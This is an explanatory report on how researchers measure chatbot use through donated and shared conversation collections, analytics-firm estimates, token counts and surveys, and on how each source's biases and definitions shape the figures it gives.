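Nobody outside OpenAI, Google or Anthropic can read the messages behind those companies' figures, so outside researchers who want the text have to get it from users. *WildChat* (2024), from the Allen Institute for AI, offered people a free chatbot if they agreed to share what they typed. *ShareChat* gathered conversations that people had already made public. Karnam and colleagues paid 300 people for their ChatGPT histories and called the collection InVivoGPT. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* collected ChatGPT conversations from a panel of volunteers for a year.

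| Collection | Who is in it | Conversations | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | People who used the free chatbot | About 4.8 million | April 2023 to July 2025 |
| ShareChat | People who published a link to a chat | 142,808 | April 2023 to October 2025 |
| InVivoGPT | 300 paid donors | 138,231 | December 2022 to January 2026 |
| State of the Prompt | 65,689 adults in the US | 3.4 million | July 2025 to June 2026 |

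None of these is a random sample of AI users, and each way of collecting conversations favours different ones.

### A free chatbot in return for consent

WildChat collected its conversations through two chatbots on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. One ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and the other on GPT-4. Visitors first saw an agreement about how the researchers would collect, use and share their chats. Those who accepted it could ask whatever they liked.

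Most ChatGPT users would never come across the site where WildChat's conversations were collected. Shreyasi Roy Chowdhury and Kiran Garimella, who collected donated histories for *Conversation-Level Evidence from India, Nigeria, Brazil, and Pakistan*, argue that this skews WildChat towards technical users. The set-up may also affect what people ask. *Trust No Bot* (2024), a study of the personal details people reveal to chatbots, warns that WildChat's users may have had an incentive to use it for sensitive or forbidden tasks. Karnam and colleagues worry instead that people may hold back when they know others will read their messages.

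Both could be right, since someone might be willing to ask an anonymous chatbot for an erotic story but not to mention their own divorce. So we can't assume that WildChat overstates or understates private use in general.

A few people also produced a disproportionate share of the data. Karnam and colleagues count 2.6 million WildChat users, about 95% of whom had a single conversation. Only 837 had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity, and a random sample of 300 of these averaged 418 conversations each. If the other 537 were similar, 0.03% of users produced about 7% of all conversations. The true concentration could be higher, because WildChat distinguishes users only by scrambled internet addresses and browser details, so someone whose address changes can be counted as several light users.

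### A third of conversations involve fiction

*AI Fiction in the Wild* (Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh, 2026) analysed more than 500,000 English-language conversations from the first WildChat release. More than a third involved some form of fiction, including original stories, roleplay, fanfiction and erotica. Heavy users dominated this kind of use.

One user wanted a story about Meredith Lexington, a Los Angeles news editor who travels back to the 1990s to stop her parents' forced marriage. The user asked for it in more than 30 conversations, changing details along the way. Others requested versions of the same story for months. Each attempt counts as another conversation about fiction, so the share of users who wrote fiction could be far below a third.

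Gupta and colleagues found that users were especially drawn to fanfiction and erotica. Erotica would be hard to spot in OpenAI's topic figures because none of the 24 labels is for it. A classifier would probably put an erotic story under "write fiction" and an erotic chat under "games and role play", and the published totals don't separate these from bedtime stories and quizzes. WildChat shows that people use these models for erotica, but it can't be used to estimate how common erotica is on ChatGPT, since people may have used the free chatbot for requests they wouldn't make from their own account.

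The public version of WildChat has been through a toxicity filter and contains about 3.2 million of the full collection's 4.8 million conversations, according to Suh and Chang (2026) in *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*. Such filters often flag sexual content, so researchers who download the public version will probably find less of it than in the full collection.

Removing that many conversations also changes the share of every other use. Suppose 40% of all the conversations are about work and the filter removes none of them. With a third of the total gone, work makes up 60% of what remains.

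### Work in the Australian data

*How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* used the filtered version. It sorted 37,845 conversations recorded in WildChat as coming from Australia, using OpenAI's category list. Most were about work. Writing was the largest topic, and translation was the most common of the 24 categories. Most users wanted the chatbot to produce something, such as text or code, rather than just answer a question.

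OpenAI puts work at about a third of ChatGPT messages. The higher share in the Australian study doesn't show that Australians use ChatGPT more for work than other people do, because the toxicity filter may have raised it. The Australian study also describes work as including academic activity, whereas OpenAI's prompt refers to work or employment, so an essay for a university course could count as work only in the Australian study. One person's 418 conversations make up more than 1% of the Australian sample, so a handful of people who translated documents every day could have helped put translation first.

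The study is more informative about what the broad categories contain. In OpenAI's worldwide figures, a question about an Australian visa and one about a flat tyre might both count as "how-to advice". The researchers picked out conversations that referred to Australian laws, institutions or services, read 100 of them, and developed ten labels, including housing, immigration and healthcare. On 100 randomly chosen conversations, the model's labels agreed well with a person's (a kappa of 0.715).

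### Links that people made public

Many AI services let users create a public web page for a conversation and send other people the link. The *ShareChat* team searched the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, for addresses that matched the pattern of shared-chat links. Software then opened each page and copied the text. These users didn't know that researchers would study their chats, so they can't have changed their behaviour because of it. *ShareChat* presents this as a major advantage over WildChat.

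A conversation gets into ShareChat only if the user thinks it is worth sharing and the archive saves the page. An answer that is funny, impressive or wrong is more likely to be included than a routine email or a confession.

There is some evidence that people leave out embarrassing chats when they share conversations. Suh and Chang had a model label conversations from three collections, and it found adult or illicit content in 1.8% of those from ShareGPT, an older set of shared ChatGPT conversations. The figure was 4.6% for WildChat and 10.4% for LMSYS-Chat-1M, which comes from a website where people try out and compare chatbots. ShareChat also reports that its collection is much less toxic than WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. But OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 2.9% of user messages in ShareChat, 3.08% in LMSYS-Chat-1M and 6.05% in WildChat, so by that measure the difference is clear only for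 WildChat.

ShareChat covers five services very unevenly, with 102,740 conversations from ChatGPT and 946 from Claude. Its topic figures are averages across the five services, which makes them hard to interpret. Seeking information is the most common topic, at 39.6% of requests, while writing accounts for only 10.1%. If the average weights each service equally, the 946 Claude conversations count as much as all those from ChatGPT, and Perplexity, an AI search engine, determines a fifth of the result despite supplying less than 4% of the exchanges. That would make information-seeking look more common than it is in the collection as a whole.

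### Donated histories

In a data donation, users get their own records from a company and pass them on to researchers. The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people the right to a copy of the data companies hold about them. Karnam and colleagues recruited ChatGPT users on Prolific and showed them how to request their files. They paid the users $5 for their conversations, another $2 for a survey, and small sums for optional files. The 300 histories contain about 825,000 pairs of prompts and replies.

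The donors had written most of these messages before they heard of the study, so it can't have had much effect on what they typed. But they could have deleted chats before requesting their files, and $5 may not have persuaded people with something to hide to take part.

The main advantage of donated chat histories is that researchers can follow the same people for years. The donors had been active for 714 days on average. Karnam and colleagues found that the share of conversations in which a donor followed at least one of ChatGPT's suggestions rose from about 11% to almost 50%. Some of that rise could come from longer conversations, because ChatGPT can make another suggestion in every extra reply. But a collection of shared links couldn't have shown the change, since it contains only the chats that each person chose to publish.

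InVivoGPT required donors to have at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity, so its findings describe committed users. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella recruited 1,252 people in four countries through Clickworker, a website for small paid tasks, and required only that they actively used ChatGPT. The median number of conversations ranged from 51 in India to 91 in Nigeria, so more than half of the donors in each country would have had too few for InVivoGPT. InVivoGPT's donors were also mostly men (61%) and rather young (44% were aged 25 to 34).

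Roy Chowdhury and Garimella acknowledge that the Clickworker sample has its own biases. The donors do paid online tasks, many are students, and a smaller share have salaried office jobs than in the general population. The researchers therefore expect their figures for work use to be lower than those for a sample of office workers.

The researchers also used an algorithm to look for topics separately in each country, and found uses that OpenAI's categories don't show. Health and wellness stood out in India and Brazil, translation between Urdu and English in Pakistan, and religious questions in Nigeria and Pakistan. OpenAI's "practical guidance" category doesn't separate questions about symptoms from questions about religious practice. These local findings depend less on who was sampled than percentages would. Even if gig workers ask about religion more or less often than other Nigerians, a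 global category list would still not show those questions separately.

Donation can also leave other researchers unable to check the results. Karnam and colleagues don't share the histories with third parties and plan to delete them within three years of the project's end. This protects the donors, but only the researchers' summaries will remain, whereas anyone can download WildChat and reclassify its conversations.

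### The Rutgers panel

The panel at Rutgers University has 73,852 members in the United States, many more than either group of donors, and the published figures cover 65,689 adults. The project calls it an opt-in panel, and its front page doesn't explain how people joined or whether the figures are weighted to match the population. Two of its reports nevertheless have "Americans" in their titles. Without weighting, and perhaps even with it, the results describe people who use ChatGPT and are willing to let a university read their chats. A large sample doesn't remove this selection bias, here or in Anthropic's 80,508 interviews.

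The panel seems to include lighter users than InVivoGPT. Its members had 3.4 million conversations over the year, an average of about 52 per adult, or one a week. InVivoGPT's donors averaged more than four times as many.

A full year of data shows patterns that a shorter sample would miss. Questions about schoolwork rise in late August and fall by half over the winter break, so a study in December would underestimate them. About one in eight conversations at 5 and 6 in the morning is about health, the highest share of the day. That share may be higher because people ask fewer questions about work at those hours, rather than because they ask more about health.

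Other results depend on broad definitions. About 7.8% of conversations involve politics, government or law, but 53% of those concern the person's own taxes, benefits, documents or legal situation. Only 43% of them, or about 3.4% of all conversations, are about society at large, so the 7.8% figure is more than twice the share that deals with public debate.

Chat transcripts also don't show what people do outside the chat. The Rutgers researchers conclude that people rarely verify what ChatGPT tells them about politics. People requested evidence in 0.22% of these conversations and mentioned an outside source themselves in 0.36%. But people can check an answer in another browser tab without telling ChatGPT, as some participants in Dscout's study did, so these figures show only that people rarely check facts within the conversation.

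### Is health 10%, 22% or 49%?

Two Rutgers reports from October 2026 differ on the share of conversations that are about health. One reports 10.2%, which makes health the largest subject, and the other reports 22%.

The lower figure comes from a language model that assigned each conversation one main subject from a list of 28, based on the user's side of the conversation. The higher figure comes from a classifier that checked every conversation for health topics, including emotional support.

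Including emotional support explains at most about 4.4 points of the 11.8-point gap. It accounts for 20% of the health conversations in the second count, and without it the health share would fall from 22% to 17.6%. The remaining 7.4 points or more most likely come from conversations in which health came up but wasn't the main subject. For example, a request for a week of dinner recipes from someone with diabetes might count under food in the first report and under health in the second. Classifier mistakes could also add to the gap. If the second classifier wrongly flagged 3% of the conversations that had nothing to do with health, that would add more than 2 points.

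The Rutgers project also reports that 49% of people had at least one conversation in the year with health as its main or secondary subject. A journalist could therefore cite the project to say that health accounts for a tenth of ChatGPT use, that it accounts for a fifth, or that about half of users ask about it.

| Source | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rutgers University | Conversations with health as the main subject, out of 28 | 10.2% |
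| Rutgers University | Conversations about health, including emotional support | 22% |
| Rutgers University | People with at least one health conversation in a year | 49% |
| Karnam and colleagues | Conversations with health as the topic | 10.1% |
| Suh and Chang, using WildChat | Conversations that touch on health or relationships, with several topics allowed | 37.3% |

Rutgers used a different category list and different people from Karnam and colleagues, so the close match between 10.2% and 10.1% is partly luck. The fact that health came first in both is more meaningful. The last figure is so high because it includes relationships and because the average WildChat conversation received about three topic labels.

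Health conversations were also unevenly spread across the panel. If each member had had 52 conversations and a tenth of those were about health, nearly everyone would have had at least one, but only 49% did. Either many members hardly used ChatGPT or some asked about health much more than others, and probably both are true.

### Telling the collections apart

An experiment by Suh and Chang suggests that even if researchers weighted WildChat's conversations to match ChatGPT's mix of topics, as pollsters weight survey answers, the two sets of conversations would still differ.

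Researchers took 50,000 English conversations from each of seven public collections, including WildChat, ShareChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. They hid the chatbots' replies and deleted obvious clues, such as the placeholders that replace names. A simple classifier trained on the remaining text could still identify the source of 53% of conversations, compared with 14% for random guessing. It could also tell two releases of WildChat apart 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

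Suh and Chang then chose conversations from pairs of collections so that both had the same mix of topics, tasks and types of follow-up, and similar lengths. For WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, this lowered the classifier's accuracy only from 78.7% to 74.9%. The categories that researchers would use for weighting therefore leave most of the differences between collections' users unexplained.

Some of these differences may not matter for measuring use. If people on one site write shorter sentences, the classifier can use that to tell the collections apart, but it doesn't distort an estimate of how many people ask about health. The experiment shows that the collections aren't interchangeable samples of the same population even when their topics match, but it doesn't show which one is closest to ordinary use.

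### The AI Observatory and the work filter

The AI Observatory, a public platform led by Anka Reuel and Shayne Longpre, launched in August 2026. According to MIT Media Lab, its seven datasets contain 24,521 conversations from 5,000 users and 52 models, dated 2023 to 2025. Longpre says no single company report gives a complete account.

Pooling datasets covers more products, but it doesn't cancel out their biases. The combined figures also depend on how many conversations each dataset contributes. Suppose half of the conversations in one dataset are about work, compared with a tenth in another. Work makes up 30% of the pool if the two contribute equally, and 40% if the first contributes three times as many conversations as the second.

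For the first Anthropic Economic Index report, Anthropic filtered the conversations to keep those about work. The Observatory's researchers found that this filter would drop about 48% of the conversations in their dataset, and that sensitive content was concentrated among those dropped.

"Concentrated" could refer to either the share of dropped conversations that are sensitive or the share of sensitive conversations that were dropped, and these can be very different. Suppose nearly half of all conversations are dropped, and 10% of those are sensitive, compared with 2% of the rest. The dropped part then contains 82% of all the sensitive conversations, even though 90% of the conversations in it are not sensitive. Someone who saw only the filtered data would put sensitive content at 2%, when the share in the whole collection is nearly 6%.

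One reply is that the 48% describes the Observatory's data, not Claude's. *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations*, a blog post from the privacy compliance company Captain Compliance, argues that public collections can focus too much on entertainment and experimentation, and may not represent how paying customers use AI at work. WildChat is good evidence for this, because it contains so much fiction and its casual and creative chats made it a poor substitute for Claude data in Anthropic's research pilot. But most of the Australian conversations were about work, so the criticism may not apply to every public collection.

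The same filter would remove different shares of different collections. In Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's data, personal use makes up 55% to 64% of conversations, depending on the country, and coursework is about as common as work. A filter that dropped only personal use would remove more than half of these conversations, and one that also dropped coursework would remove about 80%. So the Observatory's result shows that a work filter can remove a large share of conversations, but we can't use the 48% as an estimate for Claude.

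The other reply is that Anthropic built the filter to study work. When the first report came out, Deep Ganguli, who leads Anthropic's societal impacts team, said in Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025) that the company had narrowed its sample to "only conversations that are actually about work". That is a sensible way to find out which occupations use Claude. Anthropic (2026) has since added a measure of whether people use Claude for personal, educational or work purposes, so the later reports include more information about non-work uses.

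This is a good defence of the filter, but some people cite the results as if they covered all conversations. The same Axios article says that 37.2% of queries sent to Claude were in computer and mathematical fields, although the figure covers only the conversations that passed the filter. If the filter had also removed 48% of Claude's conversations, the share of all conversations would have been about 19%.

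## App-store, web-traffic and token data

Analytics firms estimate how much people use AI without reading conversations or asking AI companies for logs. They publish figures for downloads, revenue, visits and time spent. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to hundreds of AI models, publishes token counts. Readers can use these sources to compare rival products, but many of the figures come from statistical models, and most of them don't show what people used AI for.

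### Downloads and revenue

Apple and Google don't publish exact download or revenue figures for each app, but an app's rank, ratings and price are public. Apptopia's *How do you calculate your downloads and revenue estimates?* describes a typical method. The firm records these public details every hour in more than 50 countries. It also gets actual download and revenue figures from over 225,000 apps, which it uses to build models that estimate the figures for every other app. Appfigures, a competitor, uses a similar method.

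Suppose the 10th- and 20th-ranked apps in a country share their data with a firm, and had 50,000 and 30,000 downloads yesterday. From these figures and the 15th-ranked app's position, a simple model might estimate that the 15th-ranked app had 40,000. Downloads are probably hardest to estimate at the top of the chart, where there is no higher-ranked app to compare with.

Download estimates for ChatGPT, which often ranks first, differ widely. *The most downloaded AI apps in 2025* (De Clerck, 2026) gives the analytics firm AppTweak's estimate of 845.2 million for that year. Epoch AI gives 1.9 billion for October 2024 to September 2025. The two periods share nine months, so if both figures were right, people would have downloaded ChatGPT at least 1.05 billion times in the last three months of 2024, more than in all of 2025. Either one estimate is badly wrong, or the firms count different things.

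App-data firms use different counting rules. Sensor Tower's *State of Mobile 2025* (2025) counts one download per Apple or Google account, excluding updates, re-installs and downloads to second devices. For Android, it covers only Google Play, so it misses Android users in mainland China, where the store isn't available. Its revenue figures include the app stores' cut, while those in Appfigures' *AI Apps Break Revenue Records (And It's Not Just ChatGPT)* exclude it. If a store keeps 30% of a $20 subscription, Sensor Tower records $20 and Appfigures records $14. Neither firm's figures include subscriptions bought on ChatGPT's website.

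Customers have to trust a firm's description of its methods, and one firm misled them. According to the US financial regulator, the SEC (2021), App Annie used confidential data from individual companies to alter its estimates from late 2014 to mid-2018, despite promising those companies that it would combine and anonymise their data first. App Annie and its founder paid over $10 million to settle the case without admitting or denying the findings. Sensor Tower bought the firm, by then called data.ai, in 2024. App Annie's customers couldn't tell from the estimates how it had produced them, though the case doesn't show that today's estimates are wrong.

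### Visits and minutes

Similarweb estimates website visits from statistics that millions of sites and apps share with it, browsing records from a panel of devices with its products installed, data from partners such as internet providers, and public information. It observes the panel's visits and models everyone else's. Sensor Tower also has a panel, whose members supply data from their devices in return for using its apps. People who install these products may not be typical internet users, so both firms have to correct for any difference.

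Similarweb tells customers not to expect its estimates to match a site's own statistics exactly, but says the trends should agree. Even an accurate trend in web traffic can misrepresent a product's growth if people change how they reach it. Between November 2024 and November 2025, visits to ChatGPT's website grew by about 50%, while its weekly users roughly tripled. Epoch AI suggests that people were moving to the app, which these traffic figures don't cover.

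Estimates of visits to generative AI websites vary widely between firms. Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026 Report* (2026) estimates over 67 billion visits in the first quarter of 2026, or about 22 billion a month. EMARKETER's *Google and ChatGPT’s shared audience lets AI influence discovery without unseating search* reports a Similarweb average of 9.5 billion a month from June 2025 to May 2026. The firms may include different sites. The periods also differ, but growth alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

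Market share also depends on whether visits or users are counted. In September 2025, ChatGPT had nearly 80% of visits to generative AI sites, according to Similarweb data reported by The Decoder. In March 2026, Sensor Tower put ChatGPT's share of users, across websites and apps, below 50%. Rivals gained share between those dates, but the two measures could differ this much even in the same month. If everyone visited ChatGPT eight times and Gemini twice, ChatGPT would have 80% of the visits but only half of the users, because each person would count once for each product.

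### The OECD's study of web traffic

For *How people are using GenAI chatbots*, the OECD used Similarweb's estimates for 37 countries in the Global Partnership on AI from February 2024 to March 2026. For each country and month, it divided the number of people who visited the ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini websites by the country's population. It counted each person once, even if they visited more than one of the sites.

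On average, the share of the population that visited at least one of the three sites rose from about 18% in January 2025 to 28% in January 2026. Singapore had the highest share, which rose from 36% to 63% during 2025. In Japan and Türkiye, the share more than doubled.

Over half of people aged 25 to 34 visited one of the sites in February 2026, compared with about 8% of those aged 65 and over. The share of visitors aged 35 and over rose from 38% in February 2024 to 48% two years later. Men were slightly more likely than women to visit in most countries and almost twice as likely in Korea, while women were more likely to visit in Singapore, Mexico, Ireland and several others. These breakdowns are less certain than the totals because Similarweb uses an algorithm to estimate visitors' age and sex.

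The OECD researchers also write that people under 25 are much more likely to use Character.AI, an app for chatting with invented characters, than any other chatbot. But their chart appears to show the age mix of each chatbot's visitors. If so, it shows only that under-25s make up a larger share of Character.AI's visitors than of other chatbots' visitors. Far more under-25s could still be using ChatGPT.

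The average visit lasted about 4.5 minutes in mid-2024 and over 5.5 minutes in early 2026. This may be a sign of more intensive use, as the OECD takes it to be, but visits would also get longer if models answered more slowly or if people moved quick questions to the phone app and kept longer tasks on the website. Sensor Tower's totals for the first quarter of 2026, 23 billion hours over 67 billion visits, imply about 20 minutes per visit. The two studies cover different sites and countries, but a gap this large suggests that the firms also differ in how they decide when a visit ends.

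The OECD found that 27% of people used the sites in an average month in late 2025, and checked its results against two other sources. A survey by Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, found that just under 33% of people aged 16 to 74 had used generative AI in the past three months, and Microsoft estimated 30% for OECD countries. Across countries, the OECD's results had a correlation of 0.63 with Eurostat's and 0.78 with Microsoft's, so the sources broadly agree on where people use AI most.

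A correlation can't show whether the level is right, since it would be the same if the OECD had doubled every figure. The OECD attributes its lower average mainly to its narrower definition, which covers only websites and one month at a time. But the OECD's average is also a share of the whole population, including small children. If people aged 16 to 74 make up about three-quarters of the population and nearly all of the visitors, the 27% becomes about 36% of that age group. That is higher than Eurostat's figure, although the narrower definition should make it lower. This may be because the two sets of countries differ, but Similarweb's estimates could also be too high.

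### A hundred trillion tokens

OpenRouter lets developers use more than 300 models from over 60 providers through one service. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, analysed over 100 trillion tokens that passed through the service. The researchers never saw the text, but they had a record of the time, model and number of tokens for each request. Their totals for OpenRouter are therefore counts, unlike the estimates for apps and websites.

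The figures for what people did depend on a classifier. OpenRouter offers a discount to users who agree to share their data for analysis, and it classifies about 0.25% of all prompts and responses. A Google tool reads up to the first 1,000 characters of a prompt and suggests topics, which the researchers grouped into categories such as programming and roleplay. If the prompt comes from an app, those characters may be the developer's standing instructions to the model rather than the user's words.

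Roleplay made up about 52% of the tokens processed by open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Programming came second with 15% to 20%. But open-weight models handled only about a third of all tokens by late 2025, so roleplay on them made up roughly 17% of the total. Across all models, programming had grown to more than half. The same study can therefore support a headline that people mostly use AI for roleplay or for code, depending on whether the headline is based on open-weight models or all models.

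Roleplay's first place among uses of open-weight models also depends on who uses OpenRouter and why. Many of its users are developers, and people who only want to ask a question can go straight to ChatGPT or Gemini. Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that people use open-weight models for roleplay partly because these models often have weaker content filters. OpenRouter's data also leaves out people who run these models on their own computers. If a popular roleplay app sends all its traffic through OpenRouter, one developer's decision can shift the overall percentages.

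Token counts also give long conversations a lot of weight. A model doesn't store earlier messages, so an app usually resends the whole conversation with each new one. If every exchange adds t tokens and the app never shortens the history, a conversation with n exchanges uses t × n(n + 1)/2 tokens in total. At 200 tokens per exchange, a roleplay of 100 exchanges uses about 1 million tokens, as many as about 5,000 separate questions of one exchange each.

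Programming gets extra weight in token counts for a different reason. Requests about code often have more than 20,000 tokens of input because they include existing code. So we can't convert either category's share of tokens into a share of users or messages.

Aubakirova and colleagues conclude that "many users" turn to these models for companionship or exploration, contrary to the assumption that people mostly use AI for code, emails and summaries. Their data doesn't show how many users do. Nearly 60% of the roleplay tokens were about role-playing games, whose players may not be looking for companionship. The category also includes adult content and resources for writers.

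### A free offer changes the mix

The OpenRouter study suggests that a giveaway can change usage figures. For most of the period, programming often made up over 80% of the tokens that went through xAI's models. The shares for technology, roleplay and academic topics rose noticeably in late November 2025, when xAI made a model free through some consumer apps. Aubakirova and colleagues think the offer probably brought in many people who weren't developers.

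Programming's share of tokens can fall even if programmers don't change their habits. For example, if programming accounts for 80% of tokens, and newcomers double the total but use only 20% of theirs for code, its share falls to 50%.

Download counts are easy to inflate. Suppose a phone company gives its customers a free year of an AI app. A million people download it, 400,000 open it, and 100,000 are still using it three months later. Of those, 70,000 look things up, 25,000 get help with writing and 5,000 chat for companionship. The download count is ten times the number of regular users, and it doesn't show what they use the app for.

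Downloads can also understate use. Sensor Tower counts someone who has used ChatGPT every day for three years as one download, in the month they first installed it, and doesn't count someone who uses only the website. An app's downloads can fall while more people use it, because most of those who want it already have it.

### The market for companion apps

Companion apps are a good test of what market data can show, because people often cite their size as evidence of demand for AI friends and partners. Appfigures defines them as apps in which users interact with ready-made or user-created characters meant to have a real personality. Appetizer Mobile (2025) lists Replika, Character.AI, PolyBuzz and Chai as examples. Appetizer Mobile and BusinessGhana's *AI companion apps on track* both report Appfigures' figures for 2025, and DatingNews reports Sensor Tower's figures for time spent.

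| Measure | Period | Estimate | Firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloads worldwide | First half of 2025 | 60 million | Appfigures |
| Downloads worldwide | All time, to July 2025 | 220 million | Appfigures |
| Spending worldwide | First half of 2025 | $82 million | Appfigures |
| Spending worldwide | All time, to July 2025 | $221 million | Appfigures |
| Time spent in the US | First quarter of 2025 | 580 million hours | Sensor Tower |
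| Time spent in the US | First quarter of 2026 | 705 million hours | Sensor Tower |

The 220 million downloads don't represent 220 million users, since someone who tried three of these apps in 2023 and deleted them all may count three times. The top tenth of apps earn 89% of the revenue. Appfigures expected the market to exceed $120 million in 2025, which is surprisingly low, since spending at the first half's rate would bring in $164 million over the year.

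We can't tell from the hours how many people use the apps either. The 705 million hours could come from 10 million Americans averaging about 47 minutes a day, or from 40 million averaging about 12. DatingNews also reports that global time on companion apps more than doubled in the first half of 2026, but in the press release for Sensor Tower's report, that growth is for generative AI apps as a whole. In the US, time on companion apps rose by 22% in the year to the first quarter.

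Appfigures defines companion apps by their features, not by why people use them. In Sensor Tower's survey, 12% of people aged 18 to 24 had used a companion app in the past three months, but only a third of them, or about 4% of everyone in that age group, said they wanted companionship from it. The others may have been playing a game, writing a story or just curious. The true share could be higher if some people were too embarrassed to say they wanted companionship, but we still can't assume that everyone who uses a companion app is looking for a companion.

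The category also leaves out people who seek company from a general assistant such as ChatGPT. In July 2025, xAI added companion characters to its Grok app, which also answers questions and writes code. Total downloads or hours for Grok don't distinguish between these uses.

### What the market data misses

Many people now use AI inside products they already had. Google has built AI Mode into Search, and Meta has put its assistant into WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram. WhatsApp's download counts don't distinguish people who use Meta AI from people who never do. Meta claims a billion monthly users for the assistant, but Epoch AI points out that some of them may have opened it once by accident.

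Counts of visits and downloads also miss most use through programming interfaces, which let companies build a model into their own software. A bank's customers might chat with an AI every day without visiting an AI company's website. OpenRouter's figures include some of this use, but not requests that companies send directly to OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

These sources also don't show what people say to the AI, apart from OpenRouter's broad topic labels. A 20-minute session could be about homework, a divorce or a tax return. App reviews give some clues about what people use an app for, but only from those who choose to write one.

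Market data is much better for comparing products. Sensor Tower estimates that ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Gemini accounted for nearly 90% of the time spent in AI assistant apps in the first quarter of 2026. None of the three companies could calculate this from its own logs. Analysts can also use it to follow a product whose maker publishes nothing about its users, and the OECD could compare 37 countries month by month without waiting for each to run a survey.

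Such comparisons are most reliable when the same errors affect every product. If a panel has too many young people but all assistants are equally popular with them, the assistants' relative sizes will still be about right. But the errors won't cancel if people reach the products in different ways. Sensor Tower says Claude's recent growth came largely from its website, so a ranking by app downloads would understate Claude's size relative to its rivals.

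## Why surveys and chat logs disagree about work

*What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) reports survey results showing that 45% of American workers used generative AI for their jobs in May 2026. Work makes up about a third of ChatGPT messages. The first figure is a share of workers and the second a share of messages, so the two are compatible. But the survey and the logs differ widely on which parts of their jobs people use AI for. Directing an organisation's operations is the most common use in the survey but almost absent from the logs, while editing is the most common use in ChatGPT's logs and barely appears in the survey.

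### How a conversation becomes a task

Researchers usually classify uses of AI at work with O*NET, the US government's database of occupations and their tasks. O*NET has 19,530 task statements, some as specific as checking the spacing on a page with a printer's ruler. It also has 2,040 shorter "detailed work activities". It groups these into 332 broader activities, then groups those into 37, and finally into 9.

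A classifier reads a chat and picks the entry that seems to fit best. Anthropic matches a whole conversation to one task statement. OpenAI matches a single message to one of the 332 activities, and Microsoft can match a conversation to several of them.

Suppose an economics professor and an analyst at a supermarket chain each paste a table of food prices into an assistant and ask what patterns it shows. The analyst's request fits the O*NET entry "Analyze data to identify trends, relationships, or patterns" well, but the professor's belongs under "Research topics in area of expertise", because O*NET treats data analysis as part of a professor's research and doesn't list it separately for economics professors. The two prompts could be identical, so a classifier that doesn't know who sent them will probably give both the analyst's label. Bick and colleagues use the professor's request to show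 that O*NET is poorly suited to chat logs, because many of its entries combine an activity with its purpose, and a prompt may reveal only the activity.

The mistake carries over when researchers use the labels to estimate which occupations use AI. Anthropic's published method divides each task's share of conversations equally among the occupations that list the task. If 3% of conversations match a task that three occupations share, each gets 1%, even if one of them employs a hundred times as many people as another. The professor's chat would add to the total for analysts but not the total for professors.

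### The Anthropic Economic Index

The best-known figures of this kind come from the Anthropic Economic Index. Its first edition filtered out conversations that weren't about work. Anthropic now keeps them, labels each conversation as work, personal or coursework, and excludes personal ones only from certain analyses.

For the latest edition (June 2026), Anthropic took daily samples from chat, Claude Code, requests that developers send through its programming interface, and Cowork, an agent for office tasks. About 35% of chat and Cowork conversations were personal on weekdays, and just under 50% at weekends. Some work is also seasonal. On 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, tax questions were eight times as common as on an average day in May.

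The June edition also sorts conversations into more than 30 types by what Claude produced. Work conversations most often produced a document or report (20%), an explanation (9%) or a draft email (7%). These labels avoid the problem of the professor and the analyst, since a classifier can identify an email without information about the user's job.

Anthropic's findings about wages depend on the sender's job. Work conversations matched to the best-paid third of occupations used about twice as many tokens as those matched to the worst-paid third. Anthropic takes this as a sign that more valuable work needs more computing. But it infers the occupation from the task, so it may count a chief executive who asks Claude to tidy up a paragraph as an editor earning $37 an hour. The pattern shows that some kinds of task use more tokens than others, but it is weaker evidence about how people in well-paid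 jobs use Claude.

Microsoft's *Working with AI* (2025), a second index of this kind, uses conversations with Copilot, Microsoft's assistant, to score how applicable AI is to each occupation. It has the same difficulty with occupations because it also starts from the text of the chat.

### A survey that starts with the job

Bick and colleagues added questions about AI to the Real-Time Population Survey, an online survey of Americans aged 18 to 64. They used four rounds of about 5,000 people each, from August 2025 to May 2026.

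Each worker typed in a job title. The survey then listed the ten activities rated most important for that occupation in O*NET, and the worker ticked the ones they did, 4.7 on average. Workers who used generative AI for their jobs then ticked the activities they regularly used it for. Because workers who didn't use AI also answered the question about activities, the researchers could calculate what share of the people who do an activity use AI for it, which they couldn't calculate from chat logs.

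Respondents came from a commercial panel of about 15 million volunteers, so they weren't a random sample. Bick and colleagues weighted them to match official statistics on age, education, income, occupation and employment. The sample also looked much like the country's workforce on measures they hadn't used for weighting, such as earnings and industry.

They describe AI use at work as "widespread but shallow". In four out of five occupations, more than 20% of workers used it, but the highest rate of use for any single activity was 61%, for reading documents to gather technical information.

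### What the comparison found

To compare the survey with the logs, Bick and colleagues calculated each activity's share of all AI use in each source. The survey shares are based on the number of workers who use AI for each activity, while the log shares are based on the number of messages or conversations. The table shows the top activity from each source.

| Activity | Survey | ChatGPT | Claude | Copilot | Workers whose occupation lists it |
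|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directing organisational operations, activities or procedures | 4.1% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 43.0% |
| Editing written materials or documents | 0.1% | 15.1% | 3.7% | 1.6% | 2.4% |
| Designing computer systems or applications | 2.0% | 0.5% | 16.7% | 0.1% | 11.5% |
| Gathering information from physical or electronic sources | 0.5% | 3.5% | 0.7% | 23.2% | 6.6% |

The 43% in the first row is the share of workers in occupations for which O*NET lists the activity, not the share who use AI for it. Among respondents who said they did this kind of work, 33.5% used AI for it, which suggests that at most about 14% of all workers do. The zeros are rounded, and Claude's logs contain a little of this use.

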